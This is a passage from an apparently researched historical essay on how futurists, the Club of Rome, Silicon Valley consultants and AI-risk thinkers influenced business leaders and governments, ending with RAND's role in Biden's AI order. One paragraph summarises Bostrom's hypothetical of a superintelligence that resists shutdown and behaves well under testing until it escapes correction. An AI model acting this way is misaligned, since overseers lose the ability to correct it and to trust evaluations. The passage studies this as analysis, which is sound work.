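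*The Limits to Growth* had anticipated part of this criticism with a separate model of a metal like chromium, which includes rising prices, better mining technology and substitutes. The metal lasts 125 years in that model, compared with 95 in the simple calculation, and doubling the reserve adds only 20 more years. Its authors also replied that solving one problem lets growth continue until it meets another, as in the table of runs. This answers critics who relied on a single remedy, such as cheap nuclear power.

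*The Limits to Growth* does not answer the argument about continuing invention, because it mostly represents technology as a single improvement. Industrial output was growing by about 7 per cent a year in the 1960s. At that rate, cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter offsets only about 20 years of growth. If engineers instead reduced pollution per unit by about 7 per cent every year, total pollution would never rise.

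*The Limits to Growth* gave a reason to doubt that such improvement could last. It cited a sugar-processing plant where removing all the organic waste from the water would cost 100 times as much as removing 30 per cent. But an industry can also replace a dirty process with a different one, and the cost of cleaning up the old process is little evidence about that option. The dispute is therefore about how quickly people can keep inventing, and for how long. Researchers could use World3 to calculate what would follow from an assumed answer, but not to find out which answer was right.

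The order of publication made this harder to settle. The Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023), an article by the makers of a podcast about the book, says that Donella Meadows's non-technical summary came out before the team had finished its scientific report. The Yale economist Henry Wallich dismissed the book as "Nonsense". The article complains that critics had never reviewed the model, but the team had published its conclusions first, which left critics little else to review.

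### What later data can show

Several researchers have compared World3's projections with later events. Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, found in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) that the historical data resembled the standard run more than the runs with better technology or deliberate limits.

*The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) describes a later comparison of data with four scenarios from an updated World3. The data most often came closest to two scenarios. One assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other assumes exceptionally fast technical progress and ends in a milder decline. But all four scenarios fit the data to some extent, because in several respects they differ little before 2020.

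A good fit to the years of growth is therefore weak evidence about collapse. Suppose one model predicts that growth will end in 2035 and another predicts that it will continue. If the first had an 80 per cent chance of matching the data so far and the second had a 70 per cent chance, someone who initially thought them equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 53 per cent. The modellers wrote that their model was valid only up to the point where growth ends, since people would behave differently in a collapse, so the later comparisons test the part of each curve that the modellers considered valid.

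In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data and again got overshoot and collapse, so the result doesn't depend on one outdated set of numbers. But a model tuned to past data will naturally match those data, and the equations that produce the collapse are still largely those of the 1970s.

The comparisons do refute the common claim that events disproved the book within a few decades, because its standard run did not place the collapse in the twentieth century. Some of its more specific statements fared worse. The book projected around 7 billion people by 2000, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. It also expressed the hope that nuclear power might stop the build-up of carbon dioxide before the gas measurably affected the climate.

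Seefried declines to judge whether the book's predictions were right, because it was meant to make people act and so prevent what it described. That is a fair reason not to fault it for a wrong prediction where leaders acted on its warning.

### What leaders did with the book

The best evidence of influence comes from before the oil crisis of October 1973, which alone would have made leaders worry about resources.

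In July 1971, Alan Cottrell, chief scientific adviser to the British government, wrote to colleagues that Forrester's approach was the most important development of its kind since Keynes's *General Theory*, the book that had reshaped economic policy. He invited Dennis Meadows to a discussion in London. Edward Heath's government then set up an interministerial committee on future world trends. Seefried attributes the committee's creation to Forrester's book *World Dynamics* and to *Blueprint for Survival*, an environmental manifesto that drew on the MIT work.

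This is unusually direct evidence of influence, but the committee did not adopt the MIT team's conclusion. It worried about population growth in poor countries and Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials, and criticism of economic growth played no part in its work. British officials used the modellers' method and subject to study how a trading nation could secure its supplies.

In West Germany the book affected what politicians said about growth. Chancellor Willy Brandt said in June 1972 that awareness of the damage done by purely quantitative growth was spreading rapidly, though he thought the slogan of zero growth mocked the poor. His Social Democrats put "quality of life" into the title of their election manifesto that year. Richard von Weizsäcker, of the opposition Christian Democrats, told his party that growth was "not an absolute value, but a dependent variable".

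Politicians were using this vocabulary before *The Limits to Growth* came out. President Johnson had used "quality of life" in a 1964 speech, the Christian Democrats had adopted the idea by 1971, and Brandt's government had already created a department for environmental protection. The book added apparent scientific backing and a large audience. It also helped to spread the phrase "qualitative growth", which let politicians criticise growth while promising more of it. The term "sustainability" later replaced it.

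A few politicians changed their views as well as their language. Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, came to reject industrial society and eventually left the party to help found the Greens. He wanted a strong state, if necessary a dictatorship, to limit population and consumption. Erhard Eppler, a leading Social Democrat, embraced the book's argument and helped build an ecological wing in his party. Both men were already interested in such questions, so the book probably strengthened and directed their concern more than it created it.

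Elliot Richardson, a member of President Nixon's cabinet, praised the study and ordered his own inquiry. He took the early-warning view, arguing that the United States prepared for far less likely disasters. By the time the inquiry finished, critics had damaged the study's reputation and Richardson had resigned over the Watergate scandal.

Reactions within the OECD were mixed. Schmelzer (2017), in *‘Born in the corridors of the OECD’*, argues that the Club grew out of the OECD, whose officials were already rethinking growth after the unrest of the late 1960s. King's science staff encouraged this debate, while the OECD's economists were much more inclined to defend growth. King himself did not go as far as the book. He wrote in 1972 that jobs depended on industry and that the immediate task was to change the nature of growth, not to stop it.

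Business was close to the Club from the start. *The limits to growth and development?* (Melsted, Mody and colleagues, 2026) traces the Club's origins to Peccei's career at Fiat and in ADELA, an investment company that multinational firms set up to develop private industry in Latin America. The MIT team's findings surprised many of the Club's members. ADELA's corporate shareholders rose from an initial 124 to 233 by 1975, so the debate evidently didn't deter companies from investing in growth. Shell's scenario papers show that it took the argument seriously enough to answer it.

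Critics in poorer countries thought the book served the rich. Scientists at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina argued that an end to growth would preserve Western domination, and that most people already lived in the misery that the MIT team expected in the future. The Club then sponsored their rival world model, published in 1976, in which the obstacles to development were social and political. This suggests that the Club was not only trying to protect its members' wealth. But the original model could not represent the critics' complaint, because it treated the world as one unit and did not calculate how income was distributed.

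During the recession of 1974 and 1975, zero growth began to seem likely to cause unemployment, and some West German politicians saw environmental policy as slowing recovery. The book had widely changed political vocabulary and had changed the beliefs of some leaders, but the British committee, the clearest official response, did not take up the case against growth. Several governments had begun making environmental policy before the book appeared, so it should not be credited with environmental policy in general.

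### From microchips to AI

The Club began with concerns other than scarcity. In the 1965 speech that brought Peccei and King together, Peccei talked about nuclear war, the technology gap between America and Europe, computers in education and the leisure that automation would bring. He hardly mentioned pollution or resources. Melsted and colleagues write that the controversy over *The Limits to Growth* largely displaced these early themes.

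*The Limits to Growth* did warn more broadly that new technologies have social side-effects, and that political institutions change slowly and almost never in advance of a need. Its example was the Green Revolution, the introduction of high-yield crops and fertiliser. Owners of large farms could afford to adopt these first, and in places with unequal landholding they used the profits to buy machines and more land, which left labourers without work. In Mexico, farm output grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1940 and 1960, but the average landless labourer went from working 194 days in 1950 to 100 in 1960.

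The Club returned to automation in the late 1970s, when it set up a working group on technology and its risks, according to the Club of Rome's *The age of stubborn hope* (2026). Rada argued in *Impact of Microelectronics* that the new chips would affect every sector and change which countries did which work. A later full report, *Microelectronics and Society*, edited by Friedrichs and Schaff (1982), accepted that microelectronics could bring great benefits but held that society would have to direct the technology to its own needs. Its chapters covered factories, employment, poor countries, war, and what would become of people's occupations if machines did much of the work.

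The subject was well chosen, and the report came out decades before most governments had a policy on AI. The German edition, Friedrichs's *Auf Gedeih und Verderb* (1982) ("For Better or for Worse"), was in its 16th to 20th thousand within the year. But that is a tiny fraction of the sales of *The Limits to Growth*, and the report had much less influence. Even the account of the 1980s by Mbewe and colleagues doesn't mention it. The report had no striking graph and no single conclusion that a minister could repeat or attack. The gap between the two reports suggests that leaders don't respond to warnings on quality alone.

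In March 2026 the Club returned to AI with an open letter calling for an emergency session of the UN General Assembly on AGI. More than thirty people from think tanks, universities and civil society signed it, according to the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*. They warned that AGI threatened human civilisation unless governments urgently agreed on international rules. The UN had appointed a scientific panel on AI, but the Club objected that its first findings would take a year, by which time the technology would have advanced by several generations. This objection resembles the 1972 argument about delay.

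The panel was faster than that, releasing a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 in which it warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Its full report is due in 2027. The UN had created the panel before the Club wrote its letter, so the letter can't explain why governments wanted such advice.

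## How Silicon Valley's futurists reached company leaders

While the Club of Rome addressed governments and the public, a group of consultants around San Francisco sold visions of the future to companies. People in and around the same circle later introduced technology executives to the idea of superintelligence. Dated records show that some of those executives encountered the idea and then spent money on it. It is harder to establish why they came to believe it, because much of the evidence comes from their recollections years later.

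### From SRI to Global Business Network

At SRI, Willis Harman, an electrical engineer who took psychedelic experience seriously as a source of insight, wrote long-range scenarios about how people's values might change. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), a dissertation based on archival research, reports that the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare cut its funding for the work in 1972 because it wanted help with more immediate problems. Companies found a use for the work through Harman's colleague Arnold Mitchell, who turned the scenarios into a guide to changing lifestyles. The guide grew into a system that let advertisers sort consumers by their values.

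Shell's planners visited Harman before writing their mid-1970s oil scenarios. Peter Schwartz later started Global Business Network (GBN) with co-founders who included Jay Ogilvy from SRI, Napier Collyns from Shell and Stewart Brand, creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas for the counterculture. GBN brought executives together with scientists, artists and anthropologists, and its methods ranged from role-playing games about the economy to improvised dance.

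SourceWatch's *Global Business Network* counts more than 190 corporate members of GBN, in industries from oil and mining to banking and technology. It also repeats a media watchdog's complaint that Brand promoted nuclear power while more than a dozen GBN clients had a stake in it. That is a reason to check Brand's arguments, but it doesn't show that the clients influenced them.

### Trust in the planner

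Fosbrook argues that corporate scenario planning began as an attempt to supplement numerical forecasts with imagination and intuition, and that by the mid-1980s it drew its authority from its practitioners' personal standing. The sociologist Max Weber called this charismatic authority, which rests on trust in someone's exceptional qualities rather than in rules or tradition. The model practitioner was Pierre Wack of Shell. Business writers described him as a kind of seer whose spiritual teachers had trained him to notice what other planners missed.

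Much of this reputation came from a few connected people. The journalist Art Kleiner, a member of GBN, ghostwrote Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* and two other management books that praised Shell's scenarios, and retold Wack's story in a book of his own. Harriet Rubin, an editor at the publisher of the ghostwritten books, promoted the story in *The New York Times*. A manager who read the story in all four books could easily have mistaken them for independent accounts.

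The story is doubtful. Two former Shell insiders, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, called the evidence for a direct link between the scenarios and the company's strategy "circumstantial, at best". Shell almost closed the scenario unit at least three times. Fosbrook concludes that the scenarios played no specific role in anticipating the oil crises of 1973 and 1979. Bradfield reports that Shell's planners described an oil shortage in 1972, but this is compatible with Fosbrook's conclusion because a company can describe an event in a scenario without expecting it to happen.

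Clients may forgive a missed forecast more easily when they trust the forecaster rather than a method whose record they can check. GBN profited heavily from the technology boom of the 1990s and failed to foresee its collapse in 2000. The consulting firm Monitor bought GBN during the crash and later went bankrupt. Schwartz's reputation survived, as his later move to Salesforce shows. Fosbrook explains how writers and publishers built such reputations better than he explains why clients paid for the advice, partly because company archives are restricted.

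### The Long Boom

On its July 1997 cover, *Wired* promised 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world. Schwartz and the journalist Peter Leyden had written the cover article, "The Long Boom", as a history of the years 1980 to 2020. Karpf quotes its main claims in *The Curse of the Long Boom*. Russia would have the basis of a solid economy by about 2005, people would land on Mars by 2020, fossil fuels would be clean, and Americans would become more generous towards people the boom had left behind. Governments everywhere would deregulate, privatise and open their markets, and everyone would benefit.

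The 1999 book version based the boom on sustainable growth of 4 to 6 per cent a year, according to Knowledge at Wharton. At 4 per cent, an economy more than doubles in 20 years, but the American economy grew by about half in the 20 years after the book came out.

A sidebar listed ten things that could cut the boom short, and it became famous in 2021, when people shared it on Twitter as a prophecy. Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirmed that it was authentic. The list included a cold war between the United States and China, a kleptocracy in Russia, climate change that disrupts the food supply, terrorism, and a plague. It did not include uncontrollable AI. Apart from pollution, the main worry about new technology was that it might "turn out to be a bust".

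Schwartz and Leyden gave no odds for the dangers in their sidebar. If each had only a 10 per cent chance of happening, and they were independent, the chance of escaping all ten would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. On those assumptions, the uninterrupted boom announced on the cover was unlikely. Karpf observes that the article mentions the dangers only in passing and doesn't discuss how to avoid them, and he calls this kind of scenario a prediction in a "fake mustache and jaunty hat".

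Leyden wrote in 2022 that all ten dangers had appeared "in some form" without stopping the larger story. Karpf replies that people who adjust old predictions to make them seem right learn nothing from them. Both treat the list as more accurate than it was. The plague it described would have killed at least 200 million people, several times the toll of COVID-19. A more serious problem with Leyden's defence is that it is hard to say what would have counted as failure if the boom still counts as a success after all ten dangers happen.

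Schwartz and Leyden openly wanted to spread optimism. In a later video, described in Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022), Schwartz says it is much harder to imagine how things go right than how they go wrong. He may be right, but scenario planners normally write several futures so that no single one dominates, and *Wired* put only one on its cover. The article probably changed few executives' minds, since share prices were already soaring and, as Dunn points out in *The end of the Long Boom* (2022), similar arguments were everywhere. Leyden has since applied the same deliberate optimism to generative AI. Karpf, who is not worried about an AI apocalypse, objects that this optimism distracts people from how a few companies are collecting the gains.

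### A worst case becomes a forecast

Six years after the optimistic predictions of "The Long Boom", Schwartz helped write a pessimistic scenario about sudden climate change. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, wanted to know how such a change would affect American security, and the Pentagon paid about $100,000 for the work, according to the Associated Press.

*An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* (Schwartz and Randall, 2003) bases its scenario on an event about 8,200 years ago. An Atlantic current carries warm water north, where the water cools and sinks because it is salty and dense. Melting ice and extra rain dilute the salt, so less water sinks, the current slows, and the lands around the North Atlantic cool. In the scenario, the world warms until 2010, and then the current weakens. Over the next decade, average temperatures fall by up to 6 degrees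 Fahrenheit in northern Europe, droughts ruin harvests, and countries with nuclear weapons quarrel over food, water and energy.

On the first page, Schwartz and Randall called the scenario plausible "although not the most likely". The scientists they consulted had cautioned that such changes would probably affect a few regions, not the whole globe, and might be considerably smaller. Schwartz and Randall argued that the risk, though "quite possibly small", deserved attention because the consequences could be so severe. This is the usual argument for preparing for unlikely disasters, and some of the measures they proposed, such as better water management, would have been useful even if the scenario never occurred.

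The first press report kept the caveats. *Fortune* wrote early in 2004 that the study "doesn't pretend to be a forecast", in a passage that Boing Boing (2004) reproduced. On 22 February the London *Observer* ran the headline "Now the Pentagon tells Bush: climate change will destroy us" and called the study secret, although it was unclassified. A day later, Democracy Now!'s *Now The Pentagon Tells Bush* (2004) said the study "predicts" that major European cities will sink beneath rising seas, with upheaval for millions possible as early as the following year.

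Schwartz and Randall shared the blame with journalists. They had written their story in the present tense with dates, so that a storm makes The Hague unlivable in 2007, and had added that a more dire scenario "may actually be unfolding". When Borenstein interviewed both men for *Climate change could cause global woe* (2004), Randall called the event unlikely, but Schwartz said it could play out in the next five to 15 years. Schwartz also compared it with earlier scenarios that had come true, including one about terrorists crashing planes into the World Trade Center. That comparison gave readers some reason to take the new story as a forecast.

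AFP's *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned* (2004) quotes Marshall, the official who had asked for the study, as saying that much of what it "predicts is still speculation". Even he, the client, described it as making predictions. A spokesman said that the report had not fully met Marshall's needs and would not go to the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld.

The misreading persisted ten years later, when Scarborough, in *Pentagon wrestles with bogus climate warnings as funds shifted to green agenda*, judged the scenario as a set of failed predictions. One of these was that global temperatures would rise by half a degree a year, a rate that Schwartz and Randall had given only for some locations. Scarborough also wrote that people credit the report with starting the movement to treat climate change as a security issue. If that is right, the report had its effect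 through newspapers and campaigners more than through the officials who commissioned it. But a panel of retired American generals and admirals also argued in 2007 for treating climate change as a security threat, without relying on a scenario of an ice age in Europe.

### Machines too small to see

The fear of superintelligence reached company leaders through a similar mix of books, personal contacts and meetings, and it began with nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom. They could cure diseases and make most goods very cheap, but they might also copy themselves. Drexler supposed that one machine, floating in a supply of chemicals, copied itself every 1,000 seconds, and that each copy did the same. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion machines, and in less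 than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of material first.

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in the same year, to promote the technology and prepare for its dangers. The institute was close to the scenario consultants. Brand wrote the foreword to the 1991 book on nanotechnology by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit.

Bill Joy, chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was the first prominent executive to turn against the technology in public. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, proposed that humanity give up research on the most dangerous uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy attributed his change of mind partly to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and reading part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book about intelligent machines.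 He had read Drexler years earlier, but physicists had persuaded him that the machines Drexler described would not work soon. When he heard in 1999 that electronics built from single molecules were becoming practical, Drexler's warning began to seem urgent.

This account is also a recollection, but Joy published it less than two years after the conversation. He writes that futurists introduced him to the danger and that technical news later convinced him it was near.

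Joy's proposal failed. The American government announced a large nanotechnology programme in January 2000, and a 2003 law gave it a permanent basis. The law required officials to consider the ethics of using nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", but this did not slow anything down. The idea of such AI had entered federal law more than ten years before most politicians talked about it.

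Drexler later played down the risk of runaway machines, and in 2004 he and a co-author argued that manufacturers would not need devices that could replicate on their own. Others in the circle kept worrying. In an informal survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes in 2008, the median participant gave a 5 per cent chance that nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, and the same chance that superintelligent AI would. An executive who trusted the group's judgment then would have worried equally about the two technologies, but AI has since advanced very quickly while progress towards Drexler's machines has been slow.

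### How DeepMind found its first investor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people begin to improve themselves and the future becomes impossible to predict. At first Yudkowsky wanted to reach it as fast as possible. Within a few years he concluded that a machine smarter than people could destroy humanity unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals.

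The institute's annual summits presented both hopes and fears about technology. Speakers at the first, held at Stanford in 2006, included Kurzweil, Drexler, Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel helped pay for it.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were about to start DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, both spoke at the 2010 summit, according to its programme. Thiel's fund soon became the company's first major investor. Only later accounts describe how Hassabis and Legg won Thiel over. They say that Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house, and that Hassabis got Thiel's attention by talking about chess.

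The summit brought DeepMind money, but Legg already believed that advanced AI was dangerous. His 2008 doctoral thesis was about machine superintelligence, and in its closing pages he warned that such a machine would come close to absolute power. In a 2011 online interview, he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. These statements are strong evidence of his belief because he made them before the subject was fashionable. Legg has since traced his interest to reading Kurzweil around 2000. If he remembers correctly, a book of optimistic forecasts was one origin of his concern.

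When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, newspapers reported that DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board to oversee how Google used the technology. Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board restrained anyone.

People with the same contacts formed different opinions. Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute for years and knew its arguments well, but in lectures in 2025 he named Yudkowsky as an example of the sort of person who would stop all science. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became one of the main donors to work on AI risk. He says that reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 convinced him.

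### Bostrom's book and Elon Musk

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence*, which came out in Britain in July 2014, gave executives a single argument to read and pass on.

Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable machine could pursue almost any aim, including one its makers specified badly. Whatever its aim, the machine would have reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. While it is weak, it might behave well in order to survive until it no longer needed permission, and tests at that stage would falsely reassure people. If it then improved itself within days or weeks, people would have no time to correct the mistake.

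The speed of improvement matters most. If machines improve over decades, people can find and fix faults in weaker ones, although a machine that hides its aims would still be a problem. Bostrom did not claim to know the date. He and a colleague had surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) gives the experts' median answers as a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Some respondents came from a conference on general AI that Bostrom's own institute had hosted, and people who attend such a conference probably expect the technology sooner than others do.

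Elon Musk is the best-known executive whom the book is supposed to have converted. The order of events suggests otherwise.

| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hassabis warns Musk that dangerous AI could follow people even to Mars | Recollection only |
| 2013 or 2015 | Larry Page of Google calls Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines | Recollection only, and accounts disagree on the year |
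| June 2014 | Musk says he invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, which could be dangerous | Television interview |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain | Publication date |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends the book and calls AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | Post on Twitter |
| January 2015 | Musk gives $10 million for research on AI safety | Public announcement |

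Musk voiced his worry on television before the book went on sale. He may have seen Bostrom's earlier papers or an advance copy, but the simplest explanation is that the book gave him arguments for a fear he already had. If the recollection of 2012 is right, that fear came from the head of an AI company whose co-founder had long been part of the futurists' circle.

The quarrel with Page shows the trouble with relying on recollection. Musk is not the only witness, since the physicist Max Tegmark says he was there and described it in print in 2017. But Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013, while *The New York Times* places it at a birthday party in 2015. A quarrel in 2013 could have caused Musk's alarm, but by 2015 he had already been giving warnings for a year.

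The reasons leaders give for their decisions can also change over time. In 2014 Musk talked mostly about the danger of AI itself. In July 2026 he told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He may have held both worries all along, but they call for different remedies, because a rival company reduces Google's power without making AI safer.

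There is clearer evidence that the book reached other executives. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. Bill Gates told Reddit users in January 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence and agreed with "Elon Musk and some others". He publicly praised Bostrom's book two months later. Executives seem to have picked up the concern partly from one another, and the standing of the person who raised it mattered, as it had for GBN's clients.

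Technical progress is a rival explanation for executives' alarm. In late 2013, DeepMind showed that one program could learn to play several Atari games from the pixels on screen, and Google bought the company within weeks. An investor with access to such results might have become alarmed without reading any philosophy. But progress alone does not explain why executives talked about extinction rather than jobs or surveillance, an emphasis that came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's circle.

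### The meeting in Puerto Rico

Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 it brought several dozen people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. Reporters were not there, but the institute published a group photograph with names. Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's three founders attended, as did Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, and Ilya Sutskever, then a Google researcher, who co-founded OpenAI later that year. Academic computer scientists and economists came too.

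After the meeting, participants released an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people eventually signed it. The wording was mild enough for researchers who cared about software errors or unemployment to sign alongside people who feared extinction. Musk announced his $10 million gift within days. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, most of it from Musk.

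These records show that the meeting produced a decision, but they are weak evidence that it changed Musk's beliefs, because he was already one of the institute's advisers. The meeting may have had more effect on university researchers, who learned that respected colleagues took the subject seriously and that somebody would pay for work on it. Tegmark, who organised the meeting, later described it as the moment when AI safety became mainstream.

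People also left the meeting with different views. In a poll there, the median guess for human-level AI was 2045, but some researchers expected it to take centuries. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, attended. In an article later that year, he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wrote mostly about nearer risks such as software bugs, cyberattacks and lost jobs.

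### One circle, two moods

The people who expected technology to solve nearly everything and the people who expected it to kill everyone often knew one another, spoke at the same events and took money from the same donors. Some held both views, either at different times, as Yudkowsky did, or at the same time, as Drexler did in 1986. The ecologist Pueyo observes that most writers on superintelligence expect either the best or the worst imaginable outcome and consider anything in between unlikely.

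Optimism and caution both follow from the belief that the future could be enormously valuable, so the greatest optimists have the strongest reason to be careful. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" sets out the arithmetic. If a good future could last a billion years, delaying it by ten years would lose one part in a hundred million of its value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save one part in a hundred. That reduction in risk would therefore justify a delay of about ten million years.

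The calculation changes if only people alive today count. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in up to 600 million deaths, while each percentage point cut from the risk of extinction would save about 80 million lives in a world of eight billion. The delay would have to cut the risk by more than seven points to be worthwhile. People who agree about what the technology can do may therefore disagree about whether to hurry, depending on whether they count future generations and how much they think a delay would reduce the risk.

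When an optimist and a pessimist from this circle agree that superintelligence is coming, their agreement is not independent confirmation, because the belief has a shared origin. Their views also don't cover the whole range of opinion. The shared origin doesn't make the belief false, and AI's progress in the 2020s has supported it more than it has supported the views of the sceptics of 2015.

Pueyo gives economic competition as an example of what they left out. The literature treats hostile machines as a technical failure, so Pueyo supposes that engineers have solved the technical problem and every machine works as its firm intends. Firms grow by investing the earnings they keep, which are roughly their output minus wages, payments to owners, worn-out equipment and taxes. Suppose two firms each produce 100, and each spends 50 on wages, 10 on equipment and 10 on taxes. One pays its owners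 20 and keeps 10. The other pays its owners nothing and keeps 30, so it can invest three times as much and will eventually crowd out the first. Competition would push down wages in the same way, and automated firms would need neither workers nor shareholders.

The argument holds only if governments leave such firms alone and firms can exist without owners who demand a share. The second condition is not normally met now. Still, the argument describes a danger to wealthy people that better engineering would not remove, and Pueyo hoped this would make them more willing to accept political change. It appeared in the *Journal of Cleaner Production*, which few technology executives are likely to read.

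## Did AI forecasters and think tanks change what governments believed?

Musk, Altman and Thiel could act on the idea of superintelligence with their own money. Governments were slower, and before 2023 few had any policy on the most advanced AI. This section examines four episodes since then to test whether forecasters and think tanks helped to change governments' minds: President Biden's order on AI, the British summit at Bletchley Park, Vice President Vance's reading of *AI 2027*, and President Trump's change of tone in autumn 2026. In Washington and London, these organisations supplied measures and staff to governments that were already inclined to act. There is much less evidence that they changed what the leaders themselves believed.

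### RAND and the Biden order

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and its most disputed part was the reporting requirement in section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023). Any company developing a very large AI model, or intending to, had to tell the federal government about its training plans and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and how it protected them. Until officials wrote guidance on testing, the test results had to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and the possibility that the model could copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

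Reporting was required for any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and any cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to train a model at the threshold. Real clusters reach perhaps 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, so the training would take about a month.

Section 4.2 let officials see what companies were building but gave them no power to stop it. The Commerce Department sent companies a first survey on 26 January 2024 (Inside Government Contracts, *Every Quarter on the Quarter*, 2024). That September it proposed quarterly reports that would also cover companies' plans for the following six months (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office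 (Future of Life Institute, *Engaging with AI Executive Orders*). The rule was still a proposal at the time. The administration explained its reasons that July in its AI Action Plan, complaining that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (copy published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, 2025). It seems to have objected more to the regulation the reports might lead to than to the reports themselves.

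#### What RAND contributed

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had played a key part in writing these provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee that oversees technology, raised the matter in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND senior scientist Jeff Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on section 4, which contains the reporting duties.

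Matheny acknowledged RAND's help with the order days before the signing, and a RAND spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological threats, told VentureBeat that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". Nevo's centre had no direct part in the order, and he pointed out that companies had promised the White House months earlier to protect their model weights. Both sides agree that RAND sent recommendations but disagree about how much of the final text came from them.

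Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations in Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) had asked for measures on AI and on gene synthesis, which means making DNA to order.

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 of the order contained |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them | Owners report them, and officials draft a rule making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
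| Makers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Makers of models above 10²⁶ operations report how they protect them |
| Independent assessors examine these models, and the government can hold back unsafe ones | Companies report the results of their tests |
| Companies get a "safe harbor" for sharing safety problems | Nothing equivalent |
| Gene-synthesis firms must check who their customers are | A framework that encourages firms to do this |
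| Gene-synthesis firms must screen orders for dangerous sequences | The same framework, with a rule that federally funded researchers buy from firms that follow it |

The order covered five of Alstott's six subjects but generally required less than he proposed. The largest difference, shown in the third row, is that Alstott compared the assessments he wanted to the review of rocket launches, in which the government can refuse a launch, while Biden's officials would only have received a report.

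The figure of 10²⁶ is better evidence for Cruz, since Alstott proposed it six weeks before Biden signed the order that contains it. But Alstott's threshold for clusters was 10,000 advanced chips, and the order's was 10²⁰ operations a second. A leading chip of 2023 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision then usual for training, so the order's threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips. Even the matching figure doesn't show who thought of it. If RAND and the White House were exchanging drafts that summer, Alstott could have been repeating a number that an official had suggested.

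RAND's leaders also wanted the government to license advanced AI, but Biden's order did not include licensing. Matheny called for it in April 2023, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). The same month Alstott circulated a detailed licensing plan, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. The omission may reflect the limits of a president's powers more than disagreement, since a licensing system would probably have needed an act of Congress.

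#### What worried Biden

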